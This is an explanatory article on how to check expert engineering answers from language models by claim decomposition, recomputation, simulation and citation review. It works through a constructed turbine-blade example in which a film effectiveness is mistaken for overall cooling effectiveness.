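# Checking expert-level engineering answers from language models by literature review, recomputation and simulation

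## What makes an expert technical answer hard to check

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes answers to questions in ordinary language. An engineer can ask one how thick a pressure vessel should be, why a pump loses suction or how long a turbine blade will last. The answer is usually a short series of formulas, numbers and references that ends in a result. Each formula, number, source or assumption in it is a claim, meaning a statement that can be true or false by itself. For specialised questions, checking whether the answer is right mostly means reading what others have published, redoing the calculation or building a simulation.

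### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some answers cost almost nothing to check. If the model has written a program, the user can run it on cases with known results, and if the question came from an examination, a look at the answer key settles the matter. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* describes the general pattern: some tasks take far less effort to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a while to fill in and a moment to compare with its rules. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea back to psychology, where picking a name from a list is a different and easier act than recalling it, and to the theory of computation, where the P-versus-NP problem asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has quickly findable ones. (Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.)

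*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the effort of finding an answer through web research with the effort of checking one, by counting how often a model used its search tool. On BrowseComp, a benchmark in which each question describes an obscure fact by a list of conditions, such as a video game from 1992 whose series also fits several other descriptions, the model GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 uses to find an answer and 18.0 to check a proposed one. On GAIA, a benchmark that took less searching, another model, K2, needed 6.2 uses to find an answer and 5.8 to check one. Extra checking also improved GLM-4.5's accuracy more than extra searching did. About 100 additional tool uses spent on checking raised it from 35.7% to 45%, while some 560 spent on searching raised it only to 40.8%. BrowseComp answers are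 easy to check because the question lists the conditions and each one takes a single lookup.

Without those conditions, checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as solving because nobody can easily confirm the sum without adding them again. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a personal blog post, adds the case of a number that a model has read from one table in one of a million PDF files. To check it, someone has to open the file, find the table and read the number, which was the whole task. Other answers take longer to check than to produce. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet that can be proposed in a sentence takes years to test.

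In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, a perspective article on handing research work to AI systems, Feng and Liu (2026) explain why following someone else's reasoning takes so much effort. The reader of a derivation must first work out what its author meant to do, then check each step against that plan, then decide whether any departure from it is harmless or a mistake. They argue that this effort grows with the depth of the reasoning as well as its length, whereas a person who writes the derivation gains the understanding along the way. They give no timings. The argument also applies only to a checker who retraces the author's path. Someone who reaches the result by a different route, or who already has a reference solution, has much less to reconstruct.

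An answer key or a good set of test cases takes work to produce, but once it exists, every further answer to the same question is easy to check. Wei also proposes that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easily its results can be checked, and notes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and have so far been solved. He calls this a law, which somewhat overstates what is an observation with a theory attached. If it holds, models will improve fastest on the questions where users need the least help with checking.

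It is less clear that language models find checking easier than solving. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked every step of three models' solutions to open-ended mathematics problems as right or wrong, and each model then judged its own steps. The models agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right when solving. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on all the correct ones and so score exactly as well as the solver. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even the most powerful models often cannot check their own output reliably, and that training a model to solve problems better did not make it correspondingly better at checking.

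### What a cooled turbine blade does

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades on the rim of a spinning disc. The gas pushes the blades round, and the disc drives the compressor and, in a power station, a generator. The first row of rotating blades works in some of the hottest gas. Gas enters a modern turbine at up to 1,650 °C (about 1,920 K), according to *Applying Infrared Thermography as a Method for On-Line Monitoring* by DeShong, Peters and colleagues. This is far hotter than the metal can stand, so the engine sends cooler air from the compressor through passages inside the blade. Some of this air leaves through small holes and spreads over the outer surface as a protective film.

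Engineers express the result of all this cooling as the overall cooling effectiveness:

overall cooling effectiveness = (gas temperature − metal temperature) / (gas temperature − coolant temperature)

A value of 0 means the metal is as hot as the gas, and 1 means it is as cool as the coolant. DeShong and colleagues give a value of about 0.60 for modern turbine blades and vanes.

Rotation is the other burden. Seitzman (2015), in *Axial Turbines Blade and Disk Stresses, and Vibrations*, a set of university lecture notes, lists bending and twisting by the gas and stresses from uneven temperature, but names the centrifugal load as the dominant one. In his worked example of a tapered blade it comes to about 190 MPa, roughly twice the bending stress. The formula for a blade of constant cross-section takes only a few lines to derive. A thin slice of the blade at radius r has mass ρA dr, where ρ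 is the density and A the cross-section, and it takes a force of ρAω²r dr to hold that slice on its circle at angular speed ω. The root, where the blade joins the disc, has to supply this force for every slice from the hub radius r_h to the tip radius r_t. Adding up the slices and dividing by A gives the root stress:

σ = ½ρω²(r_t² − r_h²)

The cross-section cancels, so a thicker blade of the same shape along its length gains nothing.

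Hot metal under a steady load slowly stretches and eventually ruptures, even at stresses well below those that would deform it immediately. This is called creep. Engineers often relate temperature to time using the Larson–Miller parameter, T(C + log₁₀ t), where T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours and C is a constant fitted to the material, usually about 20. At a given stress the parameter stays roughly constant, so a hotter part fails sooner. In an example from Seitzman, who uses C = 25 for disc alloys, a material that reaches its creep limit in 1,000 hours at 1,400 K reaches it in 13.6 hours at 1,500 K.

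### The sample answer

The sample answer is a constructed example, not output from a real model. A user describes a blade and asks for its root stress, metal temperature and creep life.

| Information in the question | Value |
|---|---|
| Shape | constant cross-section |
| Hub radius | 0.30 m |
| Tip radius | 0.36 m |
| Speed | 12,000 rpm |
| Density of the metal | 8,700 kg/m³ |
| Relative gas temperature (in the frame that turns with the blade) | 1,700 K |
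| Coolant temperature | 850 K |
| Larson–Miller parameter at the root stress (assumed) | 28,560 |

The model replies with a root stress of 272 MPa, a metal temperature of 1,190 K and a creep life of 10,000 hours. For the metal temperature it relies on a cooling effectiveness of 0.60, and it cites a paper for that value. The numbers hang together as follows, with C = 20:

- 12,000 rpm is 1,256.6 radians per second, so σ = ½ × 8,700 × 1,256.6² × (0.36² − 0.30²) ≈ 272 MPa.
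- T = 1,700 − 0.60 × (1,700 − 850) = 1,190 K.
- log₁₀ t = 28,560 / 1,190 − 20 = 4, so t = 10,000 hours.

Nothing in this answer would make a reader who knows turbines suspect an error. The blade's hub moves at 377 m/s, within the 300 to 500 m/s that Seitzman gives as typical maximum hub speeds for high-pressure turbines, and the effectiveness matches the figure from DeShong and colleagues. The answer does have faults, but finding them requires checking the literature and building a simulation.

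### Why reading it settles so little

No answer key exists for this blade, and a direct 10,000-hour test would take almost fourteen months of continuous running. The available evidence is spread across several sources. A value for cooling effectiveness comes from measurements or calculations on a particular blade at particular flow conditions. The Larson–Miller parameter comes from creep tests on an alloy and is valid only with the constant used to calculate it. A checker who took 28,560 from the question and C = 25 from a set of lecture notes would compute a life of six minutes.

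The metal temperature also depends on physics that nobody can work out by eye. According to DeShong and colleagues, it depends on the temperatures and flow rates of the gas and coolant, the geometry, the rotation, the thermal state of the surrounding hardware, and the properties of the materials and fluids. They identify the rates of heat transfer on the inner and outer surfaces as the major difficulty. The sample answer reduces all of this to a single effectiveness value, 0.60, and the creep life is very sensitive to that value. With these inputs, the Larson–Miller formula halves the life for roughly every 15 K of extra metal temperature, and lowering the effectiveness from 0.60 to about 0.58 is enough to add that much. DeShong and colleagues quote a less steep rule of thumb, in which blade life halves for every 25 to 40 °C. By either measure, an error too small to look wrong can change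 the conclusion.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) offers a way to classify this difficulty. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the question X removes. He splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that more information could remove and a part that depends on taste. Arithmetic has no shortfall, while creative writing always has some because readers differ. In between are tasks he calls "ideally verifiable", which have a definite right answer once all the relevant facts are known, but the question omits some of them.

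The blade belongs in this middle group because its metal temperature has a true value, but the question omits the cooling passages, holes and flow rates that determine it. Majumdar proves that no model, however large, can exceed the ceiling, because processing the question further cannot add information to it. The same reasoning applies to a checker who has only the question and the answer. Rereading more carefully or asking a cleverer reader cannot supply the missing facts, which have to come from papers, drawings, measurements or the user.

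### Checking the simulation as well

A simulation can bring in some of the missing physics. Finite element analysis computes stress or temperature in a body by dividing it into small elements, and computational fluid dynamics (CFD) computes fluid flow in a similar way. Both need boundary conditions, which specify conditions at the edges of the region under study, such as the temperature of a surface or the heat flux through it. A wrong boundary condition is a typical silent error because the simulation still runs, converges and produces a plausible but wrong result.

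So the simulation needs checking too, and engineers describe these checks with three terms that have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. Code verification shows that a program solves its equations correctly, usually by comparison with a known exact solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error of one simulation, usually by refining the mesh of elements or cells. Validation compares a simulation with measurements to see whether its equations and inputs describe reality. Oberkampf and Trucano draw the same distinctions in *Verification and validation benchmarks* and note that the terminology varies between engineering disciplines.

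The NPARC Alliance's tutorial on a NASA website sums up verification as "solving the equations right", and its companion page, *Validation Assessment*, sums up validation as "solving the right equations". Verifying code aims to find and remove errors, whereas verifying a single calculation aims to estimate the size of the error that remains. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 2 Verification* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), estimates this error by repeating the calculation with different cell sizes and fitting a curve through the results. The curve gives an estimate of the exact solution, with a margin on either side at a stated level of confidence.

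None of this automatically applies to a different blade. According to the NPARC Alliance, validation holds only for the range of applications that has experimental data. In *An integrated review of multiphysics issues and challenges*, Pawar and Dondapati (2025) also describe a persistent gap between predictions and hardware in service, which they attribute to causes including manufacturing imperfections, environmental damage and cooling that weakens with use.

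### One answer or a thousand

How much checking is enough depends on who needs the result. An engineer has to make a decision based on one answer. DeShong and colleagues mention applications with a scheduled inspection every 12,500 engine hours. An operator on that schedule could not accept a blade with a life of 10,000 hours, but by the sample answer's formula, a blade only 5 K cooler would last the full interval. The engineer therefore needs to know whether this temperature is correct to within a few kelvin. The model's accuracy on other questions is useful background at most.

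An evaluator wants to know how often a model is right over many questions, and can tolerate some grading mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that a grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The grader passes 54 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, 62 in all, so the estimate is off by two points. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, they can calculate the true figure: (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60. The same grader is much less useful to an engineer who has one of the 62 approved answers, because 8 of the 62, or 13%, are wrong and the engineer can't tell from the grade which ones they are.

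An evaluator can also pay an expert once for a careful reference solution and use it to grade every model. An engineer's question may never come up again, so all the work of checking goes into a single answer. However, an engineer can respond to an unresolved claim, one that the available checks neither confirm nor refute, by adding a safety margin or measuring something, while an evaluator has to decide how to count it. If 50 answers out of 100 are right, 30 wrong and 20 unresolved, the model's score is 50% with the unresolved answers in the denominator and 62.5% without them.

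## Splitting the answer into claims and choosing which to check first

The sample answer is only a few lines long, but accepting it means accepting a citation, three formulas and several claims about physics. The answer is easier to check if you list each claim on its own line and start with the ones the conclusion depends on most.

### Writing out the claims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a routine for language models that a person can also follow. The checker goes through the answer one sentence at a time, drops anything that nobody could check, and rewrites the rest so that it makes sense alone, replacing words such as "it" or "this value" with what they stand for. The checker then splits the result into the smallest units that can still be checked separately and keeps the links between them. For example, "The blade runs at 1,190 K because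 its cooling effectiveness is 0.60" contains a temperature, an effectiveness and the claim that the temperature follows from the effectiveness.

The checker then labels each claim by type, because different types need different checks. A sourced fact must be checked against its source. A formula must be checked against a derivation or a textbook, including the conditions under which it holds, and a computed number must be recomputed. A modelling assumption, which is a simplification of the physics, may need a simulation or a measurement. A recommendation also depends on what the user needs and how much risk they can accept. The prompt for extracting claims in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists similar types: factual statements, reasoning steps, calculations, causal claims and references to rules.

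That prompt covers only claims "made in the response", so it would miss assumptions that the answer never mentions. To find those, the checker can ask, for each computed number, what would have to be true for the formula to apply to this blade. The life calculation, for instance, combines the stress at the root with a temperature of 1,190 K, which has not been shown to be the temperature there. If 1,190 K is instead the temperature halfway up the blade, where the same stress formula gives only 142 MPa, then no point on the blade has both the stress and the temperature used in the calculation.

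For the sample answer, which is constructed, the list looks like this:

| No. | Claim | Kind | Depends on | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paper reports a cooling effectiveness of 0.60 | sourced fact | – | Open the paper and find the value |
| 2 | The value applies to this blade (unstated) | modelling assumption | 1 | Compare the two blades and their flow conditions; simulate the cooling |
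| 3 | σ = ½ρω²(r_t² − r_h²) | formula | – | Derive it again |
| 4 | Only the centrifugal load matters (unstated) | modelling assumption | – | Finite element analysis with the other loads |
| 5 | The root stress is 272 MPa | computed number | 3, 4 | Recompute, with units |
| 6 | Metal temperature = gas temperature − effectiveness × (gas temperature − coolant temperature) | formula | – | Rearrange the definition of effectiveness |
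| 7 | The metal temperature is 1,190 K | computed number | 2, 6 | Recompute |
| 8 | The root is at this temperature (unstated) | modelling assumption | 7 | Simulate the heat flow in the blade |
| 9 | The Larson–Miller formula holds with C = 20 | formula | – | Find the constant used with the creep data |
| 10 | The parameter is 28,560 at the root stress | modelling assumption, from the question | 5 | Read it from creep data for the alloy |
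| 11 | Speed and temperatures stay constant (unstated) | modelling assumption | – | Look at operating records |
| 12 | The creep life is 10,000 hours | computed number | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Recompute |
| 13 | The blade can run for 10,000 hours (implied) | recommendation | 12 | Compare with the required safety margin |

Only four of these thirteen claims appear in the answer: the effectiveness with its citation, the stress, the temperature and the life. The rest come from the question or from working out what must be true for the numbers to be right.

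### Following the dependencies

The "depends on" column describes a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, call this a deducibility graph. They count a chain of reasoning as sound only if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. They use the graph to remove doubtful steps from solutions to mathematics problems without leaving later steps unsupported. In one of their examples, an older method deletes the calculation of a slope but keeps the next line, which begins "Setting these equal", so the reader can't tell what "these" refers to.

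In the sample answer, the arrows form a temperature branch and a stress branch that meet at the creep life. If the cited paper does not contain the value 0.60, the metal temperature, the creep life and the recommendation all lose their support, but the root stress is unaffected. Those three claims are then unresolved, because the real blade might still run at 1,190 K.

A correct result does not confirm the claims it was derived from. An effectiveness of 0.55 with coolant at 773 K also gives a metal temperature of 1,190 K, so a measurement of that temperature could agree with the answer even if two of its inputs were wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give a similar example, in which a true statement follows from a false one. The language model GPT-4o generated their graphs, which worked well enough to filter the solutions, but some of the arrows may be wrong.

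### Ranking claims by their effect

Changing a claim by a plausible error and repeating the calculation shows how much the claim matters. The sizes of the changes below are illustrative.

| Change to the sample answer | Metal temperature | Root stress | Computed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,190 K | 272 MPa | 10,000 h |
| Effectiveness 0.55 instead of 0.60 | 1,232.5 K | 272 MPa | 1,490 h |
| Effectiveness 0.65 instead of 0.60 | 1,147.5 K | 272 MPa | 77,400 h |
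| Coolant 20 K hotter | 1,202 K | 272 MPa | 5,760 h |
| Gas 20 K hotter | 1,198 K | 272 MPa | 6,910 h |
| Larson–Miller parameter 1% lower | 1,190 K | 272 MPa | 5,750 h |
| Density 5% higher | 1,190 K | 286 MPa | 10,000 h, if the parameter stays at 28,560 |

Cooling effectiveness ranks first because lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 heats the metal by 42.5 K and removes about 85% of the computed life. A 5% error in density changes the stress by 5% but doesn't change the computed life, because the question supplies a fixed Larson–Miller parameter. In reality, the parameter falls as stress rises, and a drop of only 1% would remove over 40% of the life. Before dismissing the density, a checker should use the alloy's creep data to find how much 14 MPa of extra stress lowers the parameter.

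The ranking also depends on the decision. An operator who needs 5,000 hours and no further margin could tolerate any one of the 20 K errors in the table, but not an effectiveness of 0.55. Rearranging the definition of effectiveness takes a minute, so it makes sense to do that whatever its rank and save the ranking for checks that take hours or days. The calculation uses the answer's own formulas, so it cannot rank effects that the answer leaves out, such as the extra stress from uneven temperature, and someone has to estimate those separately.

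Scores that count every claim equally hide this difference. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model falsify or remove the most important piece of information in answers to 6,733 questions. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits an answer into small facts and reports the share that a trusted source supports. The score dropped by only about 5–7% when the key fact was false and hardly changed when it was missing. An answer that says the solar system has nine planets can still score well if it says enough correct things about them. If a grader marked only the effectiveness wrong in the sample answer, 12 of the 13 claims would pass, for a score of 92%. Wanner and colleagues propose labelling some claims as vital and flagging the whole answer if any of those lacks support.

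### What a random sample misses

Suppose that a longer answer contains 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and that the checker has time for 10. If the checker picks those 10 at random, the chance of finding none of the errors is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

If four of 40 claims are wrong and 10 are checked at random, the first wrong claim has a 30 in 40 chance of going unchecked, the next has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on. It takes 21 checks to bring the risk of missing all four below 5%. Even then, the errors found may be trivial. A random sample of 10 has only a one-in-four chance of including any particular claim, such as the cooling effectiveness.

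If the ranking is right, checking the ten most influential claims will cover the effectiveness. It can still miss all four errors, but they would then have little effect on the conclusion. However, it gives a poor estimate of how often the model is wrong. An evaluator who wants that rate needs a random sample, which in this example would contain one wrong claim in ten on average. An engineer with a single answer can reasonably spend most of the effort on the top of the list and check one or two random claims further down, in case the ranking is wrong.

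Another reason to rank claims is that checking them is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. An answer contained 11.3 claims on average, and each claim cost about $7.50 to check, or roughly $85 per answer. Only 25% of the claims directly answered the question, and checking those alone would have cost about $21 per answer. People could look these claims up on the web, and a claim that needs a simulation would cost much more to check.

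Niwa and colleagues also tested six language models as checkers, giving each the page the annotators had used. All six were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Someone who delegates checking to a model therefore has some reason to check the most important claims themselves.

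More checks also mean more chances to reject a correct answer by mistake. If each check wrongly fails a correct claim 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a correct answer passes all 4 checks 81% of the time but all 13 checks only 51% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this trade-off for a person with a limited budget for questioning a model about a claim. Several small checks can work better than one check of the whole claim, but only if each is easy enough to make up for receiving less effort and for the additional chances to fail.

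### Errors that experts notice and errors they miss

Experts habitually check some things and overlook others. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, by Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), two experts, one in aeroacoustics and one in non-destructive evaluation (testing parts without damaging them), wrote 68 questions about their own papers. A system built on Mixtral, an old open model, answered them from passages of the papers. The experts commented on each answer, and they and a model developer sorted the comments into 49 codes. Only 20 codes appeared in both the experts' and the developer's work. The developer paid more attention to how the model extracted information, and the experts to scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader.

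The research team condensed the codes into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (plausible but invented content), incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of sources, formatting problems and system failures. Ten more scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center then each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They first read the answers and commented freely, then reviewed them again using a list of more than 30 questions based on the error patterns, such as whether every detail of a citation was correct.

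| Error | Experts who reported it unprompted | Experts who reported it in the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts were good at noticing mistakes of substance but often missed bad citations. Only one of the ten deliberately checked any citations before seeing the inventory. The figure of eight for the second pass is uncertain because the article's text identifies only five experts who found invented citation details that way, though even five is a large increase from one.

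The inventory may not explain all of the improvement, because every expert used it on a second reading and no comparison group simply read the answers twice. The experts also found it tiring. Still, most of them did not look at the references, even though they knew the papers better than anyone. An engineer checking the sample answer has probably never seen the paper it cites for the claim that most affects the computed life.

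### Where splitting goes wrong

A claim can lose its meaning when it is taken out of the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives a useful test of whether a reader can understand the claim alone and whether it still means what it meant in the answer. "The effectiveness is 0.60" fails because it leaves out the blade, the operating conditions and the word "overall". That word matters because turbine papers also report film effectiveness, a different quantity that describes how well the layer of cool air shields the blade's surface.

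Language models make such mistakes fairly rarely when they split ordinary text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual review of 410 claims found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor, such as a slight change of meaning or a sentence not fully split. These results are little evidence of how well models would find the unstated assumptions in an engineering calculation.

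Giving the checker the whole answer restores the context but can bias the verdict. When Niwa and colleagues supplied the question and full response along with the claim and the relevant evidence, the share of claims approved by one open model, LLM-jp-4, rose from 54% to 93%, despite instructions to judge only the claim. The approval rates of the two commercial models tested changed little. Writing the missing conditions into the claim itself is safer.

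Omissions are harder to deal with, because a missing statement never appears on the list of claims. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds a second list from outside sources. A language model extracts facts from documents about the question, rates each for relevance and importance, and then looks for the important ones in the answer. On one set of general questions, the documents supported about 33% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, but its answers covered only 7% of the facts on the second list. On another set, its coverage was slightly higher than its support. The models tested are small or old by now, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

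An expert can write such a list directly. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), specialists in fields such as law, medicine and materials science helped design checklists of what a good answer should contain, and one legal checklist took more than ten hours. The models' answers addressed over 67% of the required points, but the best model scored only 26.8% on a measure that combines accuracy with coverage. So a checker can learn little from a heading on "thermal stress" without reading what is under it. For the turbine blade, the list would include bending by the gas, stresses from uneven temperature, local hot spots and the scatter in creep data, none of which the sample answer mentions. It is best to write the list before reading the answer, so that the answer does not influence it.

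Finally, a conclusion can be wrong even when every claim on the list is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) showed this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model rearrange the events of each summary into a new story, so that each event was still true but the causes and effects had changed. FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, separated the accurate summaries from the misleading ones no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better when it judged the text as a whole, scoring 64% where chance is 50%.

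In a less contrived example of a misleading technical answer, one of the NASA experts asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the expert said. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

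In the sample answer, even if a paper does report an effectiveness of 0.60 and the formulas and arithmetic are correct, the predicted life is still wrong if the paper describes a better-cooled blade. The table therefore gives the step from the paper's blade to the user's blade its own line. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) recommends a related precaution, putting the pieces back together after checking them and asking whether the evidence supports the full claim. Here, the full claim is that this blade, at this speed and in this gas, will last 10,000 hours. Evidence about a different blade supports that claim only as far as the two blades are alike.

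## Checking the answer against the literature

The sample answer's computed life depends mostly on a cooling effectiveness of 0.60, which the answer supports only with a citation. A reviewer can check a cited claim by finding out whether the source exists, then whether it contains the claim, then whether the claim applies to the case at hand, and finally whether other published work agrees. This order saves effort because looking up a title may take a minute, while comparing the source's blade with the answer's can take an afternoon and is unnecessary if the source doesn't exist.

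### Does the source exist?

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles, authors and journals. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published journal articles. The team searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to remove references to non-academic material and repair badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before language models came into use, so the team counted only the increase over that earlier rate.

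By August 2025, that increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method cannot identify individual invented references, and it misses references that pair a real title with false authors.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many real ones, so finding that three references are genuine is little evidence that the fourth is. A well-known researcher's name doesn't make a reference more trustworthy either. The researchers whom Zhao and colleagues could identify in invented references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real ones. Journal publication doesn't remove the problem, since 85.3% of the invented references in the bioRxiv manuscripts the team traced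 were still there in the journal versions.

Peer reviewers at machine-learning conferences also miss invented citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in 53 of them, about 1.1%.

These rates describe papers whose authors had a chance to remove bad references. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. Models that search the web may do better, but references in an unchecked answer still deserve more suspicion than those in a published paper.

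*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated checker for physics citations, and a person can follow much the same routine by hand. The checker searches for the title in Crossref, a register of published works, then in the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then on the web. It compares the closest match with the citation field by field. It treats a wrong year or link for a real paper as a minor error and a paper that can't be found as a major one. A working link doesn't prove that the cited paper exists, because an invented title can carry the link of an unrelated real paper. On test data made from 982 physics references, many deliberately corrupted, the checker chose the right category 88.9% of the time.

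The best way to check a reference is to find the paper itself, because Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. An invented reference that several authors have copied can therefore turn up there.

### How far to trust an automated checker

Automated checkers save time on long reference lists, but many raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues built a test of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, from invented identifiers to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. The table shows some results from the main public part of the first test and from the manuscript references in the second.

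| Test | Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Looking up the DOI (a permanent identifier) only | 22% | 4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| | GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
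| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| | GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| | Their own system | 95% | 5% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more errors, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Each database covers only part of the literature, so real papers are often missing from one of them. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025, which it may not have seen in training.

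Kim and colleagues had more success with a rule-based program that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model. The best version caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged under 4% of the correct ones. However, they developed the program alongside the test and treat this result as an upper bound.

False-alarm rates also vary with the references being checked. GPT-5.2 flagged almost half of the correct references from real manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 correct references in another set, where Shi and colleagues had introduced the errors themselves. They call the two sets of results consistent, which is fair for Gemini 3 Pro but hardly for GPT-5.2. A checker that does well on neatly formatted references may do badly on an ordinary reference list.

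The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common invented references are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are invented, the 2% rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 151 of the 980 real ones, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 were invented, which is closer to the lowest rate in the experiments on raw model output, it would catch about 181 and wrongly flag about 123, and 60% of its flags would be correct. In both cases, someone has to check each flagged reference.

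For turbine papers, the publisher's site and the conference proceedings are worth searching before calling a reference invented, because databases may have poor records of older conference papers and company reports. The sample answer and the paper it cites are both fictional, but within the example the paper exists and its authors, title and year are correct.

### Does the source contain the claim?

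A source can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can detect this in American legal citations, which often give the exact page that supports a statement. The models read a legal passage and the text of the cited case or page, then judged whether the cited text supported the statement. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models noticed at least 93% of the time. When Verma changed only the page, they noticed 37–61% of the time in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs.

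The models often accepted the wrong page because it was about the right subject. Telling them to check that the cited page supported the statement helped, but it also made them reject more valid citations. Some of the gap may come from the test, since neighbouring pages can support the same statement. However, three legal analysts mostly agreed that the altered citations were wrong. Verma tested only legal text, but the same mistake is easy to make in engineering, where a paper may contain dozens of values for similar-sounding quantities.

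The checker should find the number in the paper, read how the paper defines the quantity, and note the conditions. The checker should also find out whether the author measured the number, calculated it, assumed it as an input or copied it from someone else, because only a measurement or a calculation adds new evidence.

The constructed paper cited in the sample answer does contain 0.60, in a table of "adiabatic film effectiveness". The paper is about turbine cooling, the value matches and the label includes the word "effectiveness", so someone relying on a keyword search or a quick reading would probably accept the citation.

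### Film effectiveness is not overall effectiveness

Bogard and Thole (2006), in *Gas Turbine Film Cooling*, a review of research on the protective layer of cool air over a blade, distinguish overall cooling effectiveness from film effectiveness, which they define as follows:

film effectiveness = (gas temperature − adiabatic wall temperature) / (gas temperature − coolant temperature at the hole exit)

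The formula for overall effectiveness uses the metal temperature instead of the adiabatic wall temperature, and the coolant temperature inside the blade instead of at the hole exit.

An adiabatic wall lets no heat through. Experimenters approximate one with a material that conducts heat poorly, and the wall's temperature is that of the gas right next to it. A real blade loses heat through its wall to the air in its internal passages, so the metal can be cooler than the gas film. The sample answer uses a film effectiveness in the formula for overall effectiveness, so the temperature it gives for the metal is that of the gas film.

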